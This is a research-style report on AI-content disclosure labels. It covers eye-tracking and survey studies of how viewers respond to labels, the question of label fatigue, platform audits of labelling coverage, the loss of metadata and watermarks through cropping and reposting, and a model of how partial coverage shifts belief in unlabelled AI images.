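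The mismatch result has a deeper problem, because a false label can surprise viewers only if they already have some idea of where the face came from. The researchers had picked AI faces that 169 online raters consistently judged to be AI-made, and those faces had different backgrounds from the photographs. Viewers could probably tell many of them apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about convincing fakes. The timing is also a problem, because the label was far enough from the centre that people had to move their eyes to read it. That left very little time to read the label and compare it with the face before the P3 window closed at half a second.

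After each face, participants rated how sure they were that AI had made it. Those ratings could show directly whether people believed the false labels, but the published results cover only brain activity and eye movements.

The eye movements gave clearer results. Labelled AI faces drew about 4% more fixations than unlabelled ones, while labelling real faces produced almost no increase. Fixations were about 5% shorter on labelled faces, and total viewing time hardly changed. The label seems to have made people look less steadily at the face. A bigger label might distract people more, or it might distract them less because they can read it faster.

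In the face experiment, labels did not change how soon people first looked at the picture. Kerim and colleagues report that AI labels on advertisements drew early fixations and pulled viewers' eyes away from the persuasive content. The layouts may explain the difference, because everyone in the face experiment began by staring at a cross in the middle of the screen, where the face then appeared.

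### One line or a paragraph

Publishers have more room for a disclosure in text than in a picture. In May 2026, Prajod, Cools and colleagues tested whether longer disclosures take readers more effort, in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026). They recruited 40 people on a research campus to read 12 short news articles each. The first four articles had no disclosure. For the other eight, half the readers saw a single line above each article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool," and the others saw a paragraph about AI's tasks, human review and where to report errors. Thirty people provided usable eye-tracking data.

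| Disclosure | Time spent fixating, per article | Saccades per article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 seconds | 208 |
| One line | 58.7 seconds | 222 |
| Paragraph | 49.5 seconds | 187 |

Pupil size and readers' own ratings of effort were about the same in all conditions. Prajod and colleagues suggest that readers who see a one-line label learn that AI was involved but not how, so they search the article for clues, while a paragraph-long label explains how it was used. The gap was widest for articles that AI had only edited.

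Their explanation is plausible, but the reading times for the paragraph-length disclosures are odd. One version is 64 words long, which should have added about 12 seconds at these readers' pace. Instead, the people who saw paragraphs finished nine seconds sooner than those who saw one line. They may have skimmed the disclosure, or that group may have contained quicker readers. With about 15 people in each group, a few quick readers could produce the whole gap. The reported statistics also look as if the analysis counted every article a person read as separate evidence.

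Prajod and colleagues told all 40 participants to read the disclosure before starting the article, yet six said afterwards that in at least one session they hadn't noticed it or hadn't read it. Three came from each group, so the disclosure's length made no visible difference. People scrolling through a feed rarely get such an instruction, so they probably miss labels more often.

Most participants preferred the paragraph, though six thought people would skip it as they skip cookie notices. Fifteen wanted a short line that opens into a longer explanation, but Instagram users rarely tap on labels.

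Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, made a similar comparison with 60 students at a county high school in Henan, China, in June 2025. Each student saw six replies by AI accounts to other people's posts and six news posts illustrated with AI pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw short ones ("Image is AI-generated"), and a third saw longer ones that also included a note on how the AI had learned and a request to be careful. Students looked at the news posts for an average of 2.5 seconds without a label, 2.8 with the short label and 2.3 with the long one.

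The short label raised trust in the AI accounts by 0.65 points on the rating scale and willingness to interact with them by 0.84, but it lowered trust in the news posts. The long label reduced willingness to share news by about 0.53 points. In interviews, some students said that a label on a chat reply makes it clear who is talking, while a label on news sounds like a warning. The study had 54 usable questionnaires across three groups, so the figures could easily change in a repeat. Half of the news posts were false, but the analysis found no clear evidence that truthfulness affected the students' responses, so it can't show whether labels improved their judgement.

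Chen and colleagues also report that viewers looked longer at the short label than at the long one. However, they measured gaze time per pixel, and a long label covers more pixels, so the same number of seconds produces a lower score. The same would happen to a large label in any study that used this measure.

### Small notices in a scrolling feed

None of these experiments let people scroll past a post they didn't care about. The closest evidence comes from advertising. In *Blending in or standing out?* (2025), researchers in Germany gave 152 daily Instagram users, average age 25, a mock feed of 29 posts. Eight were real advertisements with "Sponsored" in small type near the account name, close to where platforms put AI labels. Participants scrolled freely for up to 1 minute 50 seconds while a camera tracked their eyes.

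Advertisements drew 5.0 fixations on average, against 6.5 for ordinary posts, but total viewing time was only about 3% lower. The researchers then checked how viewing changed when people looked first at "Sponsored" or at a button such as "Shop now". Of roughly 128 statistical tests, 24 showed a significant change in how long people looked at some part of the post, usually a decrease. Chance alone would produce about six. People who spotted the notice early tended to move on, though some spent longer on the account's name, perhaps to check who was advertising.

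Afterwards the participants watched a replay of their own gaze and explained it. They mentioned the "Sponsored" notice 95 times as a clue that a post was an advertisement, and the way the picture displayed the product 178 times. Some saw the notice only late, or never realised that a post was an advertisement. So people often recognise advertising without the notice. A realistic AI picture has no such clues, so a viewer who misses the label on the flooded station may have no other way to tell that the picture is AI-generated.

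People who do see the label may scroll away, as they do when they see "Sponsored". That would look like success in a platform's engagement figures. But the woman on the train would still have seen a flooded station and a complaint about the drainage budget for a second, and nobody has measured what people remember from posts they leave this way.

### What people mean by label fatigue

The users in the German study have seen "Sponsored" thousands of times, whereas most AI-label experiments show each person between one and eight labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labelling might work differently from labelling the single article in their study. Exposure outside experiments is already far heavier. Instagram's 1 trillion label views in 29 days average about 34 billion a day, or 17 per user if the app had around two billion users at the time. This count includes labels that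 people never looked at.

Habituation is the simplest form of fatigue. People stop responding to a sign because they have seen it so often. Computer security researchers used eye-tracking and brain scans and found that responses weakened each time the same warning reappeared and recovered only partly overnight. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention longer. A related habit is banner blindness, in which people learn to skip the parts of a web page that usually contain advertisements.

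Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of AI labels. The face experiment could have served as one, since each participant saw 160 labelled faces in one session. Comparing the first 40 with the last 40 would have shown whether the response faded, but the researchers don't report that comparison. In Henan, the short label raised general trust in AI less among heavy internet users than among light ones. Heavy users may have grown used to labels, but they differ from light users in many other ways.

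Some evidence also suggests that people respond to AI labels because the labels are new. In *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, an AI disclosure made young TikTok users more inclined to keep watching a clip. Only 17.3% of test viewers had recognised the clip as AI-made without help, and the researchers think the label made people curious. That curiosity should fade once one in five clips has the same label.

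A label can also become less informative while people still read it. Suppose a viewer sees five labelled posts a week and three of them are deceptive. She has good reason to treat "AI-generated" as a warning. If the platform later labels every retouched holiday photograph, she might see 120 labelled posts a week, with still only three deceptive ones, or one in 40. She would be right to take less notice of the label, and larger type wouldn't change that. Researchers haven't tested this on AI labels over time. The closest hint is that readers in Wang and colleagues' study penalised labelled articles less after a short introduction to generative AI.

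Irritation is the only one of these reactions that researchers have produced with AI labels, and only within a single session. It came from the doubtful label tested by Gong and colleagues, which asked viewers to verify the video. Participants in the Instagram study were talking about whole advertisements, which are much more intrusive than labels. Some said they grew more annoyed with repetition, including one who blocks advertisements he sees too often, while others said they came to trust a brand by seeing it repeatedly.

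| Decline | How it would appear | Tested on AI labels? | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People stop looking at the label | No | Security warnings, advertising |
| Loss of meaning | People read the label but draw no conclusion | No | Argument from probability |
| Irritation | People avoid labelled posts or resent the label | In single sessions, for a doubtful label | Repeated advertisements |

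Public arguments about fatigue rarely separate these. In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) predicts that constant labels will train people to scroll past them, based on a comparison with banners and cookie notices, but presents no data on AI labels. The comparison with cookie notices is also loose, since they interrupt people and require a click, while AI labels require no action.

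Irfan's remedies include standard designs, so that people don't have to relearn each platform's label, and regular tests of whether users understand the labels. The tests are a good idea, but standard designs could conflict with the findings on security warnings, where a changing appearance kept people's attention. If a government prescribed one fixed label for every app, people would recognise it easily but might also find it easy to ignore.

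### An experiment that lasts weeks

An experiment on fatigue needs to run in people's own feeds, on their own phones, for at least several weeks. A platform could randomly assign users to see either a small label, such as China's minimum, or a band covering a tenth of the picture. It could independently assign them to see labels on about one post in 30 or one in five. Size and frequency need separate tests because a size mandate changes only size, while wider use of AI and better detection change frequency. The additional labelled posts would need the same mix of harmless and deceptive pictures, or the label's meaning would change along with its frequency.

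A fifth group would see no labels but answer the same questions. People get worse at judging content after doing it for a while. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants identified fake news correctly 71.2% of the time over their first ten answers and 60.9% over answers 21 to 30, while their accuracy at recognising AI-written items stayed near 56%. This result was exploratory, and some of the drop may be due to which participants stayed to the end. Without the unlabelled group, researchers could mistake fatigue for labels losing their effect.

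Each week the platform would add a few test posts, then ask a sample of users whether each post had a label, whether AI had made it and whether the event had happened. In the final week it would change the label's colour and position for a random half of users. If these users start noticing labels again, they had become habituated to the old design. If they notice the new label but it doesn't affect what they believe, the label has lost its meaning. Counting how many users hide labelled posts would measure irritation.

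A study of attention could be fairly small, since detecting a difference between 40% and 50% of people noticing a label takes about 400 people per group. Changes in belief are so small that detecting them takes thousands, so a study could easily be large enough to show whether people still see labels but too small to show whether labels still change their minds.

Larger labels could delay fatigue because viewers can read text that fills a strip of the picture even while looking elsewhere in it. Laboratory work on habituation, much of it on simple reflexes in animals, also found that responses fade faster when stimuli are weaker or repeated more often.

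But larger labels could also hasten label fatigue. A full-width band looks like a banner, and people have had decades of practice at skipping banners. Viewers can recognise the band by its shape and dismiss it without reading it. It also covers part of what they wanted to see in every labelled post, which gives them a reason to resent it.

The table shows both possibilities with invented numbers. At first, 60% of people notice the small label and 90% notice the large one. Each week, the share who notice the small label falls by a tenth of the previous week's level. The share who notice the large label falls by either a tenth or a fifth.

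| Weeks of exposure | Small label | Large label, same rate of loss | Large label, faster loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 73% | 58% |
| 4 | 39% | 59% | 37% |
| 6 | 32% | 48% | 24% |

If both labels lose viewers' attention at the same rate, the large label stays ahead throughout. If the large label loses attention faster, it falls behind after about three and a half weeks, and researchers who stopped an experiment after two weeks would have recommended it.

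## Audits of platforms, cropping and lost metadata

Many AI-generated posts carry no label, so label fatigue cannot affect them. Auditors measure label coverage in two ways. Some upload files they generated and check whether the platform adds a label. Others search a platform as an ordinary user would, pick out the AI-generated posts by eye and count how many are labelled. An upload test measures only the platform's detection, because the auditor doesn't declare that the files are AI-generated. A search also counts labels that creators added, but it misses AI-generated posts that the auditor doesn't recognise.

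### Uploading files known to be AI-generated

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

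The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test from the same month. Reporters made one clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube added a notice, but viewers had to open the description to see it, and it didn't mention AI. Because the test used a single clip, it can't show how often platforms label AI videos.

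Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the generator, the upload device and the platform.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report the most recent upload test in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular generators for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool made both, so they had 17 files. They posted these from an empty account on each platform and checked for labels 24 hours later.

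| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The platforms in the September test labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. The two tests don't reliably show a trend, because the second used more generators and only one or two files from each. But the increase in Instagram's labelling is too large to be chance. In March it apparently ignored C2PA metadata, and in September it labelled the files from OpenAI, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, all of which carried that metadata.

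Fifteen of the 17 September files contained some machine-readable sign of AI, but platforms didn't always label them. TikTok didn't label either OpenAI file and YouTube didn't label the OpenAI video, although all three had valid Content Credentials. YouTube did label a video from the generator Luma whose only mark was a visible watermark, so it must have used something other than metadata, perhaps the detection system it introduced in May.

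Upload tests make platforms look better at labeling AI content in one respect, because nobody had edited the files or tried to hide their origin. But many creators declare their AI use and the auditors never did, which makes platforms look worse.

### Counting labels on posts already in circulation

For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), the research group AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in June 2025, including #trump, #health and #history. It used accounts set up in Spain, Germany and Poland and examined the top 30 results for each search. Two people coded every post independently, looking only at the pictures so that captions and labels couldn't influence them. They disagreed on about 10% of posts in the first batch and 4% after that.

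About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and roughly half of those posts disclosed it. Those disclosures include hashtags that creators wrote themselves, which TikTok accepts even when a viewer has to expand a long caption to see them. On Instagram the researchers found only 13 AI posts, and three of them (23%) had a label. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 50%. The Instagram label was often a click away in the app and didn't appear on the website. Instagram had fixed the website by August 2026.

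Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched for posts, choosing topics to match the risks that the EU's Digital Services Act asks platforms to reduce. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of their keywords concerned risky subjects, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and five concerned AI. Three researchers then checked 500 randomly selected posts for deepfakes, which EU guidelines define as realistic content that shows something that exists or could exist and that a viewer might mistake for authentic.

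The 400 posts from the risky searches included 43 deepfakes. Fourteen of these (33%) had an AI label, added by the platform or the creator. If the 43 were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 20% and 47%. Deepfakes in the whole set of 500 posts had a median of 160,000 views. Posts found by searching for AI terms were much more likely to have labels, possibly because people who write "madewithai" in a caption also tick the disclosure box.

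Some AI labels were also visible only when viewers opened the description. Across the full collection, 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, compared with all of TikTok's and X's.

The researchers also counted marks inside the picture, which few studies do. Of 141 posts they judged to be AI-generated or computer-rendered, 31 had a visible watermark or written notice in the image. On 14 of those, the only mark was a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner. The mark in the picture was the only disclosure on six posts, while the other 25 also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption.

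The researchers called a post AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear turned out to have AI labels. Missed fakes make it hard to tell whether 33% is too high or too low, because platforms may label convincing fakes less often than crude ones, but software can easily catch files with intact metadata however good they look. Pairs of coders checked most of the sample. They initially agreed on what counted as a deepfake 84% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

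AI disclosure may be worse in advertising. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a scan by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company checked 37,768 files from Facebook and Instagram advertisements in September 2026 and flagged 3,379 as AI-made or altered. Advertisers mentioned AI in the text of only two. Resemble AI profits from alarm about fakes, relied on its own detector to identify them, and searched the advertisers' wording but not Meta's labels. It also checked 971 files for provenance metadata and found none. The files came from Meta's public archive and Meta may have removed the metadata, so this doesn't show that advertisers left it out.

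All of these audits predate 2 December 2026, when Instagram decided to stop recommending unlabelled realistic AI posts and the EU's grace period for existing generators to start marking their output ended. In November, X was testing a new way to detect and tag AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Coverage has probably risen since the audits, and wrong labels on real photographs may have risen with it. In spring 2025, Gao and colleagues found 13 platforms that said they labelled AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal against a mistaken label. Instagram now lets creators request a review (Hutchinson, 2026).

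### Where the marks disappear

When someone uploads a video, the platform usually makes smaller copies that load quickly on a phone. These copies contain the metadata only if the platform's software writes it in again. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts where they could and found that most of the metadata was missing. The invisible watermarks from Google and OpenAI were still detectable. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

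Losing the metadata at this stage doesn't affect the first platform if it has already read the record. But if somebody downloads the flooded-station video and posts it on another app, that app receives a file with no record of its history.

A platform can receive intact metadata and still fail to interpret it. IPTC, which maintains the news industry's photo metadata standard, attributed many of the gaps in Indicator's March audit to this problem. Meta's generator declared AI use in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same declaration inside a C2PA record. Instagram read the first kind and LinkedIn the second, so each missed files that the other would have caught. Pinterest read both but could interpret only OpenAI's version of the C2PA record, which was simpler than Google's. IPTC recommends that generators write the declaration both ways, which seems an easy fix. It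 wouldn't help when a platform reads the record but doesn't disclose the result, which Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator sometimes happens.

Watermarks have a similar weakness, because only the right detector can find them. Meta puts one called Content Seal into every picture from its Muse Image generator and says its detection tool works on cropped pictures, according to The News International's *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images* (2026). *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos* (Sarwar, 2026) reports that when Reuters tested the tool in July 2026, it failed to recognise Meta's own pictures in more than half of cases after cropping. The watermark may still have been in the pixels, but it doesn't help viewers if the tool can't find it.

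The table compares the four kinds of mark in general terms.

| What happens | Words inside the picture | Label drawn by the app | Metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone crops the file | lost if near the edge | not part of the file | depends on the editing software | often survives, but detection can fail |
| Someone takes a screenshot | kept | kept only if it is in the shot | lost | may survive |
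| The platform compresses the file | kept, perhaps blurred | unaffected | usually lost | usually survives |
| Someone reposts it on another app | kept | lost | lost if the first app removed it | survives, but the new app needs the right detector |

Each kind of mark fails in a different way, which is a good reason to use several. Most marks that are lost are lost by accident, when people crop pictures to fit a format or take screenshots because it's quicker than downloading. A law against tampering does little to prevent these accidental losses.

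India's final rules forbid companies to let users remove labels or metadata but don't require a common format. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* points out that each company may therefore invent its own format, and foreign platforms might not be able to read it. It adds that without cryptographic signing, nobody can tell whether the metadata has been altered. Tech Policy Press' *India bets on AI detection* concedes that people can strip or forge metadata even under an open standard, but argues that such a standard is a sounder basis for enforcement than detection alone. The audits support that view only if platforms read the standard, and in March 2026 several didn't.

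### A band that a crop removes

Words inside the picture seem the most durable of the marks in the table, but how well they last depends on where they are placed. Suppose the man with the flooded-station scene makes a vertical video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, and his tool prints a full-width notice 192 pixels deep along the bottom. The notice covers exactly 10% of the frame, so it would have met India's abandoned rule.

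He then reformats the video to 4:5, a common shape for posts in a feed. At a width of 1,080 pixels, a 4:5 frame is 1,350 pixels high, so he has to lose 570 pixels of height. A centred crop takes half from each end:

(1,920 − 1,350) / 2 = 285 pixels

The crop removes 285 pixels from both the top and the bottom, so it cuts off the whole band, which was 192 pixels deep. It would also remove a band of that depth along the top, or the small text that China requires if the text sat within 285 pixels of either edge. He may not have meant to hide anything.

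Making the band deeper would solve this, but the band would take up a lot of the picture. To leave a notice covering 10% of the cropped frame, it would have to fill the 285 pixels that the crop removes plus another 135, a total of 420 pixels, or 22% of the original video. Wider crops would require an even deeper band, because a square crop removes 420 pixels from each end and a landscape crop removes about 656, leaving the middle third of the picture.

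Moving the band inwards is easier, but it covers part of the picture people want to see. If the band began 285 pixels from the bottom, the 4:5 crop would leave it intact, and it would take up 14% of the new frame. To survive a landscape crop, it would have to lie within the middle 608 pixels, where the passengers are, and would fill almost a third of the cropped frame.

### Labels that a crop can't easily remove

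A label printed over the subject of a picture is hard to crop out without losing the subject too. It harms honest uses most, because a newspaper illustration or satirical clip with words across the faces is close to useless. The words may also hide clues that would help a viewer judge the scene, such as a passenger with six fingers. A faint, see-through mark damages the picture less but is harder to read, especially on a small screen. It can also be removed. After OpenAI put a transparent logo on Sora's clips, The Washington Post found that online services for stripping it soon appeared.

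A label that moves around the frame can stay visible for part of a cropped video. Suppose the notice spends ten seconds at the bottom of a 30-second video, ten in the middle and ten at the top. After the 4:5 crop, viewers would see it only for the middle ten seconds, and someone who extracted the first eight seconds and cropped them would have a clip with no label. Faster movement would close that gap but make the notice more distracting, since people's eyes follow moving objects. A moving label would also cover each part of the scene at some point. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a moving AI label affects belief, and the method can't help with still pictures.

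An app can leave the image uncovered by drawing its label outside it, as TikTok does beneath the account's username. Cropping the file doesn't remove such a label, and the app can keep the text readable at any screen size. But the label isn't part of the file, so when someone uploads the cropped station video to a second app, that app has to recognise it as AI-generated before it can label it. In the September test, X did so for fewer than half of the uploads. A size mandate for app-drawn labels would therefore cover less of the image than one for toolmakers, but it would apply only to posts that the platform had already identified as AI-generated.

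A burned-in notice is useful where no platform recognises the file, for instance when a picture circulates in private messages. A small notice in the corner would inform some of those viewers with little effect on the image. The case for a band covering a tenth of the frame is weaker, because the crop that removes the small notice also removes the band.

### Combining coverage with belief

Incomplete coverage lowers belief in the AI pictures that have labels and may raise it in those that don't. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggested weighing one against the other with an estimate of coverage, and the audits now provide some. In their German experiment, a label reduced the perceived authenticity of an AI picture by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unlabelled pictures gained 0.019. If c is the share of AI pictures with a label, the average change across all AI pictures is

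−0.091c + 0.019(1 − c)

The two effects cancel when 0.110c = 0.019, or at a coverage (c) of about 17%. Below that, labels would make AI pictures slightly more believable on average.

The 0.019 gain is an average over photographs and AI pictures. The gain for unlabelled AI pictures alone was 0.011, which could have been chance. Using that figure lowers the break-even to about 11%. The table shows the results for both gains at the coverage rates from the audits.

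| Coverage | Where the rate comes from | Average change, spillover 0.019 | Average change, spillover 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Instagram uploads, March 2026 | +0.004 | −0.003 |
| 33% | deepfakes on risky topics, August 2026 | −0.017 | −0.023 |
| 61% | uploads to four platforms, September 2026 | −0.048 | −0.051 |
| 100% | no audit | −0.091 | −0.091 |

When 33% of AI pictures carry labels, average belief in AI pictures falls by 0.017, or about 0.05 SD. That is a quarter of what researchers call a small effect, and less than a fifth of the drop if all AI pictures carried the same labels.

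The break-even figure is very rough. The 95% interval for the spillover runs from 0.006 to 0.031, which alone puts the break-even anywhere between 6% and 25%. The larger problem is that the German experiment measured the spillover only with half of the AI pictures labelled, and the formula assumes that it stays the same at every level of coverage. It may not. Viewers who see very few labels have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one. If the spillover grew in proportion to coverage, it would be 0.038c, and the average change would be

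−0.091c + 0.038c(1 − c)

This is negative at any coverage above zero, so there would be no break-even. At 33% the average change would be about −0.022. But viewers can't see the coverage rate, and a few labels might be enough to persuade them that the platform checks everything. The spillover would then stay near 0.019 or exceed it, even at low coverage. An experiment that labelled 10%, 30% and 90% of the AI pictures for different groups could settle this. Until someone runs one, the result at 33% is safer to rely on than the exact break-even point, because it is negative under both assumptions and even at the top of the spillover's interval.

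The average also treats all AI pictures alike, but platforms don't label them at random. Suppose a platform labels 60% of harmless AI pictures, whose creators have no reason to hide how they were made, but only 10% of deceptive ones. With the constant spillover of 0.019, belief in the harmless pictures falls by 0.047 on average and belief in the deceptive ones rises by 0.008. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives some support to this pattern, since AI posts on risky topics had labels less often than posts that openly mentioned AI. Labels that viewers can find only by opening a description probably have little effect too. If only 60% of the labels were directly visible, as on Instagram, 33% coverage would be equivalent to about 20%, and the average change would shrink from −0.017 to −0.003.

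On these numbers, doubling the share of pictures labelled would lower average belief more than doubling the label's effects. If a larger label doubled both the direct effect and the spillover, as would happen if twice as many people noticed it, the average change at 33% coverage would double from −0.017 to −0.035. In the headline experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, the two effects did grow roughly in proportion when the warning became more conspicuous. Keeping the small label and doubling coverage to 66% would bring the average change to −0.054, because viewers would believe each newly labelled picture less, and that picture would no longer gain belief from the spillover.

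The break-even point wouldn't move, since it depends only on the ratio between the two effects. On a platform with coverage below that point, a larger label would increase the unwanted rise in belief. At 10% coverage, with a constant spillover, the average rise would go from 0.008 to 0.016.
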